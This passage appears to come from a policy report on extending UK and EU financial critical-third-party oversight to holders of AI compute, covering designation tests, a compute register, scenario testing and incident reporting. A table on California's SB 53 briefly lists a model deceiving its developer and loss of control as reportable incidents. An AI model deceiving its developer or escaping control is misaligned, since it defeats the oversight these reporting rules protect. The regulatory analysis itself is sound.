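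The Treasury has carried out only the cloud half of the recommendation. When it named the first four companies, Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, welcomed the decision and suggested that the government might eventually need to consider specific AI firms, a softer position than the committee took in January. According to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review, an independent review for the Financial Conduct Authority, predicted that much of the critical infrastructure of financial services would run on AI by 2030 and recommended closer coordination between the critical third parties regime and other resilience rules.

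A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of UK financial firms' high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to the firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure does not show how many firms depend on the same developer, which regulators need to know to apply the legal test. UK regulators should get better data after 18 March 2027, when new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers take effect. They intend to use the reports to find candidates for designation. The European Central Bank has said that shared AI providers can expose firms to the same risks even when the firms use AI for different tasks (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*).

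EU officials went further than the British ones at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, indicating that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The officials gave no timetable and announced no designation. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) gave much the same account. A company that wants to be on the list can use the voluntary route instead of waiting for the annual assessment.

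Substitutability may be the hardest threshold for an AI developer to reach. A bank can often switch from one company's model to another's after rewriting its instructions and repeating its tests, whereas a bank that has spent years building its systems around one cloud provider's databases cannot leave quickly. But the threshold would be met if switching were too hard for 10% of the firms in a single category, and switching gets harder as firms build agents and internal tools around a particular model.

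A bank may also reach a developer's model through a cloud provider or a software company, so its main contract is with that company rather than the developer. The rules on subcontractors should cover this if the registers record the chain accurately. In Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), the European Central Bank identified subcontracting as an issue for the next phase of oversight. The EU authorities are also putting pressure on AI suppliers through their customers. On 31 July 2026 they issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier models, and the law firm Goodwin advised suppliers in *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) to expect closer scrutiny of their security, governance and subcontracting.

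If the authorities were to designate OpenAI or Anthropic, they would oversee the service that banks use, which is access to finished models. They would want to know whether that service could survive a data centre failure, so they would learn something about where the developer rents its compute. The half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and training in 2025 would hardly concern them, since a halt to that work would not affect banks for some time.

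### A register for compute

A designation test for compute holders would need its own register, with entries filed by holders as well as customers. Customers supply the entries in the financial registers, so a holder without customers would not appear in them.

The basic entry should be a cluster, meaning a group of chips that operators run as one machine. If Microsoft rents a cluster from a smaller cloud company and then rents it to a developer, all three might report the same chips, and adding up their reports would count them three times. With one entry per cluster, each company can be listed under it as landlord, owner, operator or tenant.

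Each entry would give the location, the type of chips, and their number in H100-equivalents. The type matters because software written for Google's TPUs does not run on Nvidia chips without extra work, so spare Nvidia capacity is only a partial replacement for TPUs. The entry would also record how much each tenant uses, which tasks cannot wait, and where the tenant would go if the cluster failed.

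Registers in finance mostly record contracts. A compute register would also have to record who can start, stop or reassign the machines, because an intruder needs those powers rather than a contract. One outside company might manage two clusters with different owners, and a regulator would want to treat those clusters as one when assessing the risk of capture.

The register would be a security risk, because a list of the world's largest clusters, with their locations, tenants and administrators, would be very useful to anyone planning a drone strike or a break-in. The EU authorities publish the names of critical suppliers but keep the registers confidential, and a compute authority would need to be even stricter. It might hold the administrators' details separately, or inspect them at the holder's premises without copying them.

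### Candidate measures

The simplest measure is a holder's share of total capacity, counted in H100-equivalents. The total is difficult to establish reliably when some of the chips are in countries that will not report them. A government could count only the chips on its own territory or under its own companies' control, but the share would then be a weaker measure of a holder's global importance.

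The next criterion is the number and importance of the organisations that depend on the provider. The EU's two 10% thresholds could be adapted by using a tenant's compute in place of a bank's assets. A compute holder would qualify if it served at least 10% of the organisations that rent frontier compute and those organisations used at least 10% of the rented total. Importance could work as it does for systemic banks, so that one tenant with urgent work, such as monitoring a country's networks for intruders, might count for as much as several ordinary ones.

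But requiring a provider to pass both 10% thresholds would work badly for compute, where contracts tend to be few and very large. Amazon, for example, built a site for Anthropic alone. A holder that rented a quarter of the world's capacity to a single developer would have one customer out of perhaps 200, or 0.5%, and would fail the test for the same reason as the supplier with the 45 largest insurers. For compute, passing either threshold should be enough.

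The last measure is the number of months it would take to replace the holder. A rough formula is:

T = (L − S) / N

Replacing lost compute takes (L − S) / N months, where L is the compute that customers have lost and need back, S is the spare compute they can get elsewhere at once, and N is the new compute that other holders can offer them each month. If L is 25 units, S is 5 and N is 2, replacement takes ten months. A regulator would also want to know how long it takes to replace only what customers urgently need. If that is a fifth of what they lost, L is 5, and the spare compute covers it immediately.

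S and N are harder to estimate than L. Holders have a commercial interest in not revealing how much capacity is idle, and in a real emergency everyone would ask for it at once. The answer also has a natural ceiling of about two years, the time it takes to build a large American data centre if the chips are available. In the EU consultation, some respondents proposed similar tests for data and software, such as treating a supplier as critical if leaving it would take more than 12 months and cost at least 5% of a financial firm's IT budget.

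### Two invented holders

Suppose the world has 100 units of frontier compute. Holder A owns 25 and rents them to 40 customers. Holder B owns 30 and uses them all itself, for research and its own products. A hostile actor has 10. Various lawful companies own the other 35 and rent them out, so 60 units are rented. In total, 200 organisations rent compute.

| | Holder A | Holder B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all capacity | 25% | 30% |
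| Outside customers | 40 | 0 |
| Share of renting organisations | 20% | 0% |
| Share of rented compute | 42% | 0% |
| Months to replace for customers | 10 | Nothing to replace |
| Result of the dependency test | Critical | Not critical |
| Defenders' ratio to the hostile actor after an outage | 6.5 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| The same ratio after a full capture | 1.9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

Holder A easily passes the dependency test because it serves 40 of the 200 organisations and supplies 25 of the 60 rented units, and its customers would wait most of a year for a full replacement. Holder B has no customers and fails at the first threshold, so the regulator never uses its judgement. Yet the capture of Holder B would leave the defenders worse off. The test gives a reasonable answer about outages, because few outsiders would suffer if Holder B's machines went offline, but the wrong answer about capture.

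Real holders are usually less clear-cut than this. If Holder B's products include a chatbot or a model that businesses pay for, it has customers, and a test based on services would count some of them. A regulator could widen the definition of a dependant to include everyone who relies on the company's products. This would cover most commercial AI developers, and also Meta, because people and businesses rely on its apps. But the result would then depend on how popular the products were, so two companies with identical clusters could get opposite results because only one had released a successful app. A laboratory that used all its compute for training and released nothing would still fall outside the test.

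### Adding a capacity threshold

The direct fix is to designate any organisation that controls more than a set share of capacity, whether or not it has customers. This would include Holder B however it used its machines. At the end of 2025, a 5% threshold would have covered each of the largest American owners.

Because the data are rough, the threshold would have to be well away from the shares of the companies it is meant to separate. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of Google's TPUs means the company's share could be anywhere from about 22% to 27%. If the threshold were 25%, lawyers could argue for years about whether Google exceeded it. A 5% threshold would clearly include Google, although there might be a dispute about a company with 4% or 6%.

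A fixed number of chips would be easier to check than a share, but it would soon be out of date. OpenAI's compute doubled about every six months in 2024 and 2025. A yearly list would also lag badly. The EU rules let the authorities use data as old as 31 December of the previous year, so a list they publish in mid-November can rest on figures more than ten months old. A holder growing at OpenAI's pace would have more than tripled its compute in that time. Requiring holders to report quarterly and to tell the regulator when they cross the threshold would solve most of this problem, but it would mean more paperwork.

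The threshold also needs a rule about control, because a rule based on ownership would miss OpenAI, which rents chips, and one based on use would miss the companies it rents from. It is probably safest to count the same chips toward both the owner's and the tenant's totals whenever both could redirect them. Companies might also split their chips among subsidiaries or partners to stay under the threshold. The EU assesses a corporate group as a whole, which would address splitting among subsidiaries but not among separate companies that share a cluster.

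A capacity threshold would bring in some holders whose failure would harm few people outside the company, and requiring them to prepare for outages on their customers' behalf would achieve little. The duties should therefore depend on the reason for designation. Holder A would owe its customers continuity, as suppliers do under the financial rules, and both holders would have to protect their machines from being taken over. A legislature would also need a new justification for the power, because financial law protects the stability of finance and the people who use it, while a rule for Holder B would protect people who have no dealings with the company.

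Another option is to copy the British approach and let a minister designate any holder whose failure or misuse could threaten public safety. This could catch cases a formula would miss, such as a medium-sized holder with very sensitive tenants. But it would be less predictable, and would invite lobbying from companies whose investment the same government is probably trying to attract. The first British designations came more than 18 months after the rules took effect. Applying a threshold automatically, and letting a minister add holders below it, would limit the damage from delay.

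Neither repair determines how low the threshold should be. In the earlier hypothetical, a capture of 4.3 units did as much harm as an outage of 30, yet a holder with 4.3% of the world's compute would fall below a 5% threshold. If capture is the main worry, a threshold of 1% or 2% looks more sensible, but it would cover smaller cloud companies with fewer security staff and less money for compliance. The list would grow well beyond the handful of very large holders that a regulator could hope to know in detail.

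## Resilience duties and testing

Once the UK Treasury designates a supplier, the supplier must make its services resilient, test them and report the results to the regulators. In the EU, under DORA, banks and other financial firms are responsible for most of the testing, while the Lead Overseer, one of the three supervisory authorities, assesses how well the supplier manages its risks. The EU's arrangement would not work for a compute holder that rents out none of its chips, because it has no customers to run the tests.

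### What the UK rules require

The three UK regulators issued separate rules with the same content, beginning with six fundamental rules (Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA, 2024). A critical third party must act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, be prudent, have effective systems for managing risk, and organise its affairs responsibly. It must also be open with the regulators and tell them anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to know.

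The duty to be open covers every service the supplier sells to financial firms, while the other five rules cover only its systemic services, the kind that justify designation. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), the regulators' guidance, lists news that the regulators expect to receive, including important acquisitions, a change in the countries a service runs from, and the handover of a service to another company. They also want a warning when a minor incident is about to become serious. The duty to be open may be the most useful of the six rules for compute, since a regulator would learn that a holder had given an outside operator control of a cluster.

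The eight operational risk and resilience requirements are more specific.

| Requirement | What the supplier must do | A possible equivalent for a compute holder |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Appoint a contact for the regulators, make clear who is responsible for what, and act on lessons from incidents and tests | Name the people who can take decisions for a whole region at night |
| Risk management | Identify, monitor and manage internal and external risks | Include stolen administrator passwords as well as power cuts |
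| Supply chain | Manage risks from suppliers and take reasonable steps to make the essential ones cooperate | Cover building owners and makers of chip software |
| Technology and cyber resilience | Take reasonable steps to keep the underlying technology resilient, and test it regularly | Test the software that controls the clusters |
| Change management | Assess, test and approve every change beforehand | Try an update on one cluster before the rest |
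| Mapping | Document the people, suppliers and technology behind each service, and how they depend on one another | Record which staff and software control which clusters |
| Incident management | Set a maximum tolerable disruption and keep a playbook for incidents | Rank workloads by how long each can wait |
| Termination | Prepare for an orderly end to the service | Help tenants move their models and data |

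The regulators explained their choices in the Bank of England's policy statement *Operational resilience* (2024), which has the same title as the guidance. The draft rules required suppliers to ensure that their technology was resilient. After two respondents called for a more proportionate rule, the regulators reduced this to "reasonable steps". Two other respondents pointed out that outages often begin in a supplier's internal systems, such as the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. The regulators agreed that suppliers must map these too. Amazon's October 2025 outage began in such a system. The Treasury had not yet designated Amazon, so the company had no duty to map its systems for the UK regulators.

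The deadlines run from the day a designation takes effect. For Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, that was 13 July 2026, according to the law firm Katten's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). They had three months, until 13 October, to send the regulators an interim self-assessment. They have twelve months, until 13 July 2027, to finish their maps, write the playbook, rehearse it with customers and run their first scenario tests. As of December 2026, none of them has had to complete a test under the regime, and no results are public.

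Suppliers must update the self-assessment every year, explaining how they meet each requirement, what they have learned from incidents, and in which scenarios they could not keep a service within its limit. The people in charge of the service should approve the self-assessment.

A scenario test checks whether a supplier could keep a systemic service within its limit after a severe but plausible disruption. Under the guidance, suppliers should run such tests at least once a year. The scenarios should regularly include the loss of a key subcontractor, a building, essential staff or the power supply, as well as tampering by a malicious insider and a failure during a major update. Where appropriate, suppliers should repeat a scenario under worse conditions, for example at peak hours or in extreme weather.

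The playbook exercise mainly tests communication. The supplier simulates an incident with a sample of its customers, who then comment on the information and help they received. Banks do not have to take part. The regulators first proposed an exercise every year, but now require one every two years to make participation easier.

### How much disruption is tolerable

A supplier sets a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service, which is the point at which the effects of not restoring the service would become unacceptable, given the risk to the financial system. At least one measure of this level should be a length of time. The supplier should assume that the disruption has already happened, regardless of how likely it was. It should also allow for busy periods, because a backup site that can handle demand on a quiet Sunday may be overloaded on a payday.

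Banks already have to set and test their own limits on disruption, called impact tolerances in the PRA's *Scenario Testing* (2022). The regulators at first expected each supplier's limit to be compatible, as far as possible, with its customers' limits. Several respondents thought this might be impossible, because banks choose different tolerances for similar services and a supplier may not know which of those services depend on it. UK Finance (2024), the banks' trade association, asked the regulators to clarify how the two limits should relate. The regulators dropped the expectation. A supplier must tell its customers its limit and should encourage them to say how quickly they need the service back.

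A provider's recovery limit may not match what a bank needs. Suppose a bank must resume payments within four hours and needs one hour to restart its own programs once the cloud service returns, so it needs the service back within three hours. If the provider has set its limit at six hours, it can pass its test even though the bank misses its deadline. The bank would at least know this in advance, and could arrange a backup or negotiate a stricter contract.

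A supplier that chooses its own limit also has a reason to choose a loose one. According to the Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), the regulators look closely at how suppliers set their limits and can raise concerns in the letter they send each supplier after a yearly review, but they do not set a figure. One respondent to the consultation suggested that the regulators tell each supplier, without naming anyone, the shortest tolerance that each of its services must support. The regulators did not adopt this, but a compute regulator probably should, since its register would already record which of the tenants' tasks cannot wait.

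### Simulated attacks in the EU

DORA requires almost every financial firm to test the systems behind its critical functions at least once a year. Article 26 also requires the most important firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test, a simulated attack on their live systems, at least every three years (*Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, Springlex online edition, 2022).

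The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how firms are tested with a simulated attack. Systemically important banks, clearing houses and securities depositories have to take part unless the authority in charge excuses them. The firm selects the critical functions to attack, and a small control team runs the exercise in secret so that the firm's defenders respond as they would to a real intruder. An outside company typically spends about four weeks studying the firm and the groups most likely to target it. The testers, or red team, then have at least twelve weeks to break in and reach agreed targets, called flags. If they get stuck, the control team can give them information or access so that they can try the later stages. Afterwards the testers and defenders replay the attack together.

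Attacking live systems can crash them or expose data. The control team therefore has to assess the risks beforehand, and the testers may not deliberately interrupt critical functions.

Cloud providers are involved in the tests because banks run critical functions on their machines. If forty banks each ordered a simulated attack on the same provider every three years, the provider would face more than one a month. DORA allows a pooled test instead, in which several banks take part, one of them directs the work and the provider hires the outside testers. The law allows this only where the provider's involvement in separate tests could harm its service to customers outside finance or the confidentiality of their data (recital 60, in the edition published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Every bank in the pool keeps its own obligations.

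Separately from these tests, the Lead Overseer assesses under Article 33 of DORA whether the provider has sound arrangements for managing the risks it creates for financial firms. The assessment covers the security and availability of the services, the physical protection of data centres, governance, continuity plans and incident handling. It also covers the provider's own testing and audits, but the EU does not prescribe a scenario test like the UK's. The Lead Overseer then draws up a yearly oversight plan for the provider.

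A regulator would learn more about capture from a simulated attack than from any other test in the two regimes, because a red team tries to take control, whereas a scenario test starts from a failure and measures the recovery. At a compute holder, the red team's target, or flag, could be the power to start a job on somebody else's cluster. Simulated attacks under DORA would rarely get that far, because the banks choose the targets and have no reason to send testers after a research cluster. A compute regime would have to put the testing duty on the holder and let the regulator choose some of the flags.

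### A scenario test for a compute holder

The UK's scenario test is a good starting point for testing how AI compute providers would handle outages. For example, a hypothetical company rents out a region of 100,000 AI chips. One tenant uses 60,000 of them, linked into a single cluster, to train a model. Another 30,000 run trained models for ordinary customers, and the remaining 10,000 run AI models that monitor the networks of hospitals and power companies for intruders. The same software assigns all of these machines to tenants, starts and stops their jobs, and checks which staff may give orders.

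In the scenario, a bad update stops the control software across the whole region at 2 p.m. on a busy weekday. The chips still have power, but nobody can start, stop or move a job. Some jobs might keep running for a while without the software, but the test assumes the worst case, in which they all stop at once.

Monitoring of the hospitals and power companies must continue because they can least tolerate an interruption. The strictest of these customers can accept 20 minutes without it and needs five of those minutes to reconnect its own systems, so the holder sets its limit at 15 minutes. The holder plans to move the work to a second region, which has 4,000 idle chips and another 12,000 running experiments that contracts allow it to pause. This is enough, because monitoring needs 10,000 chips at peak times, the same number it has in the first region.

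The holder runs the test twice. While mapping its systems, it found that staff log in to the second region through a system hosted in the first, so the second test also takes that login system down. Staff then have to fetch emergency passwords from a safe.

| Step | First run (minutes) | Second run (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure and decide to move | 3 | 3 |
| Log in to the second region | 1 | 12 |
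| Save and pause the experiments there | 3 | 3 |
| Load the models onto the freed chips | 5 | 5 |
| Redirect the customers' network data | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 25 |

The holder passes the first run by a minute and fails the second by ten. Until staff can log in and pause the experiments, only the 4,000 idle chips are available, less than half of what the watch needs. A separate log-in system for each region would fix this. It would cost more and give the security team two systems to defend, but an intruder who broke into one would reach only one region.

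The evidence should be records that other people can check. Time-stamped logs would show when each step began and ended. The holder would also plant harmless imitation break-ins in the network data, so everyone could see whether the relocated models caught them. A list of everyone who used an emergency password is just as important, because an intruder might cause an outage to make staff bypass the normal checks. One of the hospitals and someone from the regulator could watch the test.

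To pass, the second region must be checking all new network data within 15 minutes at peak load and detecting as many of the planted break-ins as the first region did. Within an hour, it must also have checked the data recorded during the gap. Each use of an emergency password must match an order that two authorised people approved.

Cloud testing works well for this service and for the 30,000 chips that run finished models for other customers. Both run many copies of a program, each handling separate requests as a website does, so another region can take over as many requests as it has chips for. If it has too few chips, customers wait longer or the holder turns some away.

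A training run is different because all its chips work on one model and constantly exchange results over very fast connections. If some stop, the rest usually have to wait. To move the run, the holder would need 60,000 free chips of the same type, already linked together. If each chip draws as much power as OpenAI's did in 2025, the reserve needs about 67 megawatts. At the revenue per megawatt that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a new data centre, leaving it idle would cost about $130 million a month in lost sales. No holder would do that voluntarily, and a regulator would struggle to justify requiring it for work that can wait.

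For training, a better test is whether the run can restart without losing much. If the tenant saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, every two hours, a sudden stop destroys two hours of work at most and one hour on average. With a ten-hour outage and one hour to restart, the total delay is:

10 + 1 + 1 = 12 hours

The outage accounts for most of this, so more frequent checkpoints would save little. The test could require the tenant to lose no more than two hours of work and to resume training within two hours of the software's return. The holder should prove this by loading a real checkpoint, since a checkpoint is useless if it is damaged or locked behind the failed log-in system. Keeping a copy in another region solves the log-in problem, but it also creates another copy of a valuable model that could be stolen.

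The British rule measures whether a service can continue, but if an intruder takes over the control software, the operators may want to stop the service. Machines that keep running without that software help in an outage, but after a takeover the operators need another way to stop them. The regulators' list of scenarios includes malicious insiders, so a supplier might well test for a takeover, but it would still pass or fail on how quickly the service came back. A compute regulator should therefore repeat the scenario with an intruder in control and measure how long the operators take to shut the region down.

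### Objections to the tests

In the 62 responses to the UK consultation, suppliers generally wanted to rely on their existing certificates and internal tests, while financial firms wanted more information and accountability. Three objections would also apply to compute.

A test covers only the scenarios that somebody has imagined. The regulators address this mainly by expecting suppliers to assume that disruption will happen, whatever its cause. Losing a cloud region has much the same effects whether the cause is a bad update, a fire or a drone strike, so one good test also prepares staff for causes that nobody thought of. Suppliers should also draw their scenarios from past incidents, near misses and threat intelligence, and share them in advance with customers and regulators, who may notice gaps. The regulators can ask for extra tests when a new risk appears.

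This approach works well for outages but less well for capture, because an intruder reacts to what the defenders do. The guidance also treats a scenario as plausible if it is consistent with past events or a reasonable extrapolation from them. Nobody has publicly documented the capture of a large compute holder, so a company could argue that the scenario is too remote to test. A compute regulator should settle this in advance by requiring companies to test at least one capture scenario.

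The second objection is that companies assess themselves too favourably. One respondent doubted that self-assessment would give suppliers enough reason to improve and recommended regular independent reviews. The regulators declined to make such reviews routine, but they can order one from an outside expert when they see a need. They also tell suppliers to avoid an excessive "good news culture" and to point out their own weaknesses, and suppliers must correct false or misleading information as soon as they discover it. In the regulators' view, certificates are no substitute because they tend to confirm that a control exists, not that it works.

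These safeguards are reasonable for a cloud provider, partly because the banks that use it receive its yearly self-assessment and can compare it with their own experience. If a holder of AI compute has no customers, its regulator would be the only outside check and should probably require independent reviews from the start.

A detailed account of a supplier's weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker. One respondent argued that the danger of telling customers too much outweighed the benefit, and that sharing would lead suppliers to give the regulators vague assessments too. The regulators still required suppliers to share the yearly self-assessment with customers, but let them remove sensitive passages first. They kept the interim self-assessment and the playbook from customers, and suppliers need to produce supporting documents, such as audit reports, only on request.

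These precautions mostly limit what customers see. The regulators still receive every supplier's full self-assessment, so a thief who stole their files could learn about all the suppliers at once. A theft from a compute regulator would be more harmful, since its files could help someone take over a cluster as well as disrupt it. Doing without the maps would also be dangerous. In the example above, a map of the shared log-in system would show an intruder where to start, but without one the holder might not have found the fault until a real outage.

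## Reporting incidents

Regulators need to find out about real failures as well as those planned for tests. In the EU they hear mainly from the banks and other firms affected, and in the UK from the supplier. Either route would alert them to a serious outage. But an intruder could secretly use a compute holder's machines without harming a bank or disrupting a service, and neither regime would then require a report.

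### One failure, two routes

Suppose a large cloud provider's log-in service breaks at 9 a.m. on a Monday and comes back at 3 p.m. Forty banks in eight EU countries and ten British banks depend on it.

Under DORA, each of the forty EU banks decides for itself whether it has had a major incident. Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. It defines a major incident as one that badly affects the systems that support critical functions. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772, a major incident must affect a critical service and pass at least two of six thresholds.

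| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of financial counterparties, or more than 10% of daily transactions |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, or a likely breach of regulatory requirements or loss of clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a service behind critical functions |
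| Geography | Effects in at least two EU countries |
| Data | Loss or corruption of data that harms the business or its compliance with the law |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

A malicious break-in that could lead to data losses is reportable without meeting a second threshold. Of the DORA criteria, this one comes closest to covering a capture, but it applies only to systems that support the bank's own critical services.

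One bank notices the failure at 9.10 a.m. Two hours later its service is still down and more than a tenth of its clients cannot log in. At noon its staff classify the incident as major. The bank must notify its national authority within four hours of that decision, so by 4 p.m., an hour after the log-in service comes back. If its staff had taken longer to classify the incident, the latest possible deadline would have been 9.10 a.m. on Tuesday, because the law also sets a limit of 24 hours from when the firm became aware. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification. The final report, with the root cause, is due within a month of the last intermediate one, so the full explanation may arrive about five weeks after the failure.

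Each of the forty banks must file three reports, so one broken log-in service can generate 120 reports to eight national authorities. Those authorities pass the details to the three European Supervisory Authorities and the European Central Bank (ECB), which can then alert other countries. A provider may file a joint report for several firms, but only if they are in one country under the same authority and that authority permits it, so the provider in this example would need at least eight joint reports.

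The provider has a separate duty to report incidents under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law. It must warn the cybersecurity authorities in the country of its main EU office within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and submit a final report within a month. DORA does not oblige the provider to report incidents to its Lead Overseer, although the Lead Overseer can ask about them.

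In the UK, a critical third party reports incidents directly to the financial regulators and the firms affected. It must report any incident that seriously disrupts a systemic service, or that has seriously harmed, or may harm, the data and other assets that financial firms have entrusted to it. It must send an initial report as soon as practicable after it becomes aware of the incident, an update whenever the situation changes significantly, and a final report within a reasonable time of fixing the problem. The rules set no deadline in hours. In the example, the British regulators could know by 10 a.m. what has failed, which services it affects and when the provider expects to restore them.

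### What each route shows

The British route is quicker, and the report comes from the provider, which knows what broke. A bank may know only that its customers cannot log in. If forty EU banks name the same provider, officials can work out that the failures are connected, but they have to collect the banks' reports first.

The EU's reports contain information that no supplier has, such as how many customers a bank turned away and what the outage cost. They are also a check on suppliers that play down their failures. In the UK the supplier judges whether a disruption is "serious", which gives it some room to avoid reporting one. From March 2027 the UK regulators will also receive standardised reports from financial firms. Having reports from both suppliers and firms is better than having either alone.

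### What the EU counted in 2025

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), published in June, gives the first yearly count under DORA. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. Banks accounted for more than 60% of them and payment companies for another 16%. About a third affected more than one country, and 8% affected more than ten.

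The count covers only incidents for which firms had filed a final report by 5 February 2026, so it excludes about 15% of those notified. Even an incident discovered on 31 December would normally have had a final report by 4 February, so most of the missing incidents probably had late reports or were still open. Some firms also entered dates in the field for money recovered, and one misapplied the criteria for so long that it inflated its sector's total.

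Firms classed only 10% of the incidents as cybersecurity-related, while system failures made up 51%. The authorities took the low number of cyber incidents as a sign that existing safeguards work, but advised firms to strengthen their defences because of highly capable AI tools, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). The low number is weaker evidence about intrusions that are hard to detect, since firms can report only what they notice.

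Firms traced 29% of major incidents to a third party and 68.9% to no third party, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). These are shares of incident reports, and one failure can produce many reports. Small banks in the same group often share a provider for their core systems, so a single fault there can cause dozens of major incidents. Suppose sixty banks each have one failure of their own in a year, and a shared provider fails once, affecting forty others. Third parties then account for 40 of the 100 reports but only one of the 61 failures.

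The 29% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often firms suffer incidents caused by others, but a poor guide to how often suppliers fail. It also does not separate out the 19 suppliers on the EU's critical list. The European Supervisory Authorities expect to identify incidents at those suppliers more easily once they link the incident reports to the registers of contracts.

### Why the central bank's figure is lower

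*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, a November 2026 article for the ECB by Wendelborn and three co-authors, reports that around one in five incidents at euro-area banks began with third-party providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). That share is about a third lower than the EU authorities' figure, although both are based on reports under DORA.

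The ECB looked only at banks in the euro area, while the EU-wide count includes insurers, payment companies, stock exchanges and firms in countries outside the euro. This could explain part of the gap. Banks filed about 60% of the EU reports. If a fifth of those came from third parties, the share among all other firms would have to be about 43% to bring the total to 29%:

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 43% ≈ 29%

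A share that high is possible, but it would be surprising if the mix of firms were the whole explanation.

The periods covered probably matter as well. The ECB's chart of root causes runs from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, and the one-in-five figure may well cover the same months. The EU count covers only 2025, when two unusual events each led many firms to report. In February a storage fault stopped T2, the central banks' own payment system, for about ten hours, and in April a power cut hit Spain and Portugal. Reports from these events would make up a smaller share of a count that included three more quarters.

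The definitions may also differ. The EU authorities count failures at other financial firms and infrastructure providers as third-party failures, and PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* interprets the category to include technology companies inside a bank's own group. If the ECB counted only outside technology suppliers, that alone would make its third-party share lower. EconoTimes did not report which definition the ECB used, so this is a guess.

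Neither share is much of a guide to the worst case. According to the ECB, most major incidents had a limited impact and none has yet become systemic in the euro area's banking system, but its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned of heavy reliance on a small cluster of providers in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). A compute regulator overseeing perhaps twenty holders would learn even less from percentages, and should record each failure once, with a list of everyone it affected.

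### Reporting duties that already apply to AI

Some AI developers and data centres already have to report incidents, under laws that have nothing to do with finance.

| Law | Who reports | Main events | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and, under the code, serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the event |
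| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| NIS2 Directive | Companies that sell cloud or data-centre services in the EU | Significant disruption of the service or harm to others | 24 hours |

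The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Developers of such models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that let someone run a copy of it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined.

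SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the state would have lost its best chance to limit the damage.

NIS2 has the shortest deadlines of the three and puts the duty on infrastructure companies. But it covers service providers, and according to its preamble, "data centre service" should not include data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A holder that uses all its chips itself, like Holder B in the earlier example, would not be covered unless it also sold another service on the law's list. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, was broader and covered in-house data centres of 10 megawatts or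 more. At the power use of OpenAI's chips in 2025, 10 megawatts is enough for about 9,000 H100-equivalents.

A 2022 US law will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, once the agency's detailed rule is in force. The law does not cover physical break-ins.

### What the owner sees and the developer does not

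The AI Act and SB 53 require the model's developer to report incidents, and the time limits start when the developer learns of the incident. Many developers rent their machines from cloud companies. An intruder who steals an administrator's password at the cloud company could copy a developer's weights from storage without touching any of the developer's own accounts. The cloud company's staff might find traces of the theft while the developer sees nothing unusual. Unless the contract requires the cloud company to tell the developer, the developer's deadline may never start.

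In other cases there is no developer to inform. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to run a job on 5,000 idle chips for three days. No customer's service slows down, so no bank reports under DORA. The UK rules would apply only if the password also gave access to financial firms' data. No known developer's model is involved, so nobody has a duty to report under the AI Act or SB 53. NIS2 is the most likely to apply, because the Commission's detailed rules for cloud companies treat a malicious break-in that could cause severe disruption as a reportable incident. A lawyer could still argue that this break-in would not cause disruption, because the intruder wants the machines to keep running.

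The largest gap in the existing rules is that the infrastructure owner has the weakest duty to report a capture, even though it may be the only party that knows about one.

### A report for compute

A compute rule should require whichever organisation controls the machines to report four kinds of event, whether or not it has customers.

| Event | Threshold | First notice to the regulator | Who else hears |
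|---|---|---|---|
| Lost capacity | A tenth of the holder's chips in one region out for an hour, or an urgent service down for longer than its limit | 4 hours | Affected tenants, at once |
| Intrusion into control systems | Any unauthorised use of an account or program that can start, stop or reassign machines | 1 hour, by telephone | Cybersecurity agency at once, tenants when the regulator agrees |
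| Stolen model weights | Any copying, or good reason to suspect it, whether or not harm has followed | 4 hours | The developer, at once |
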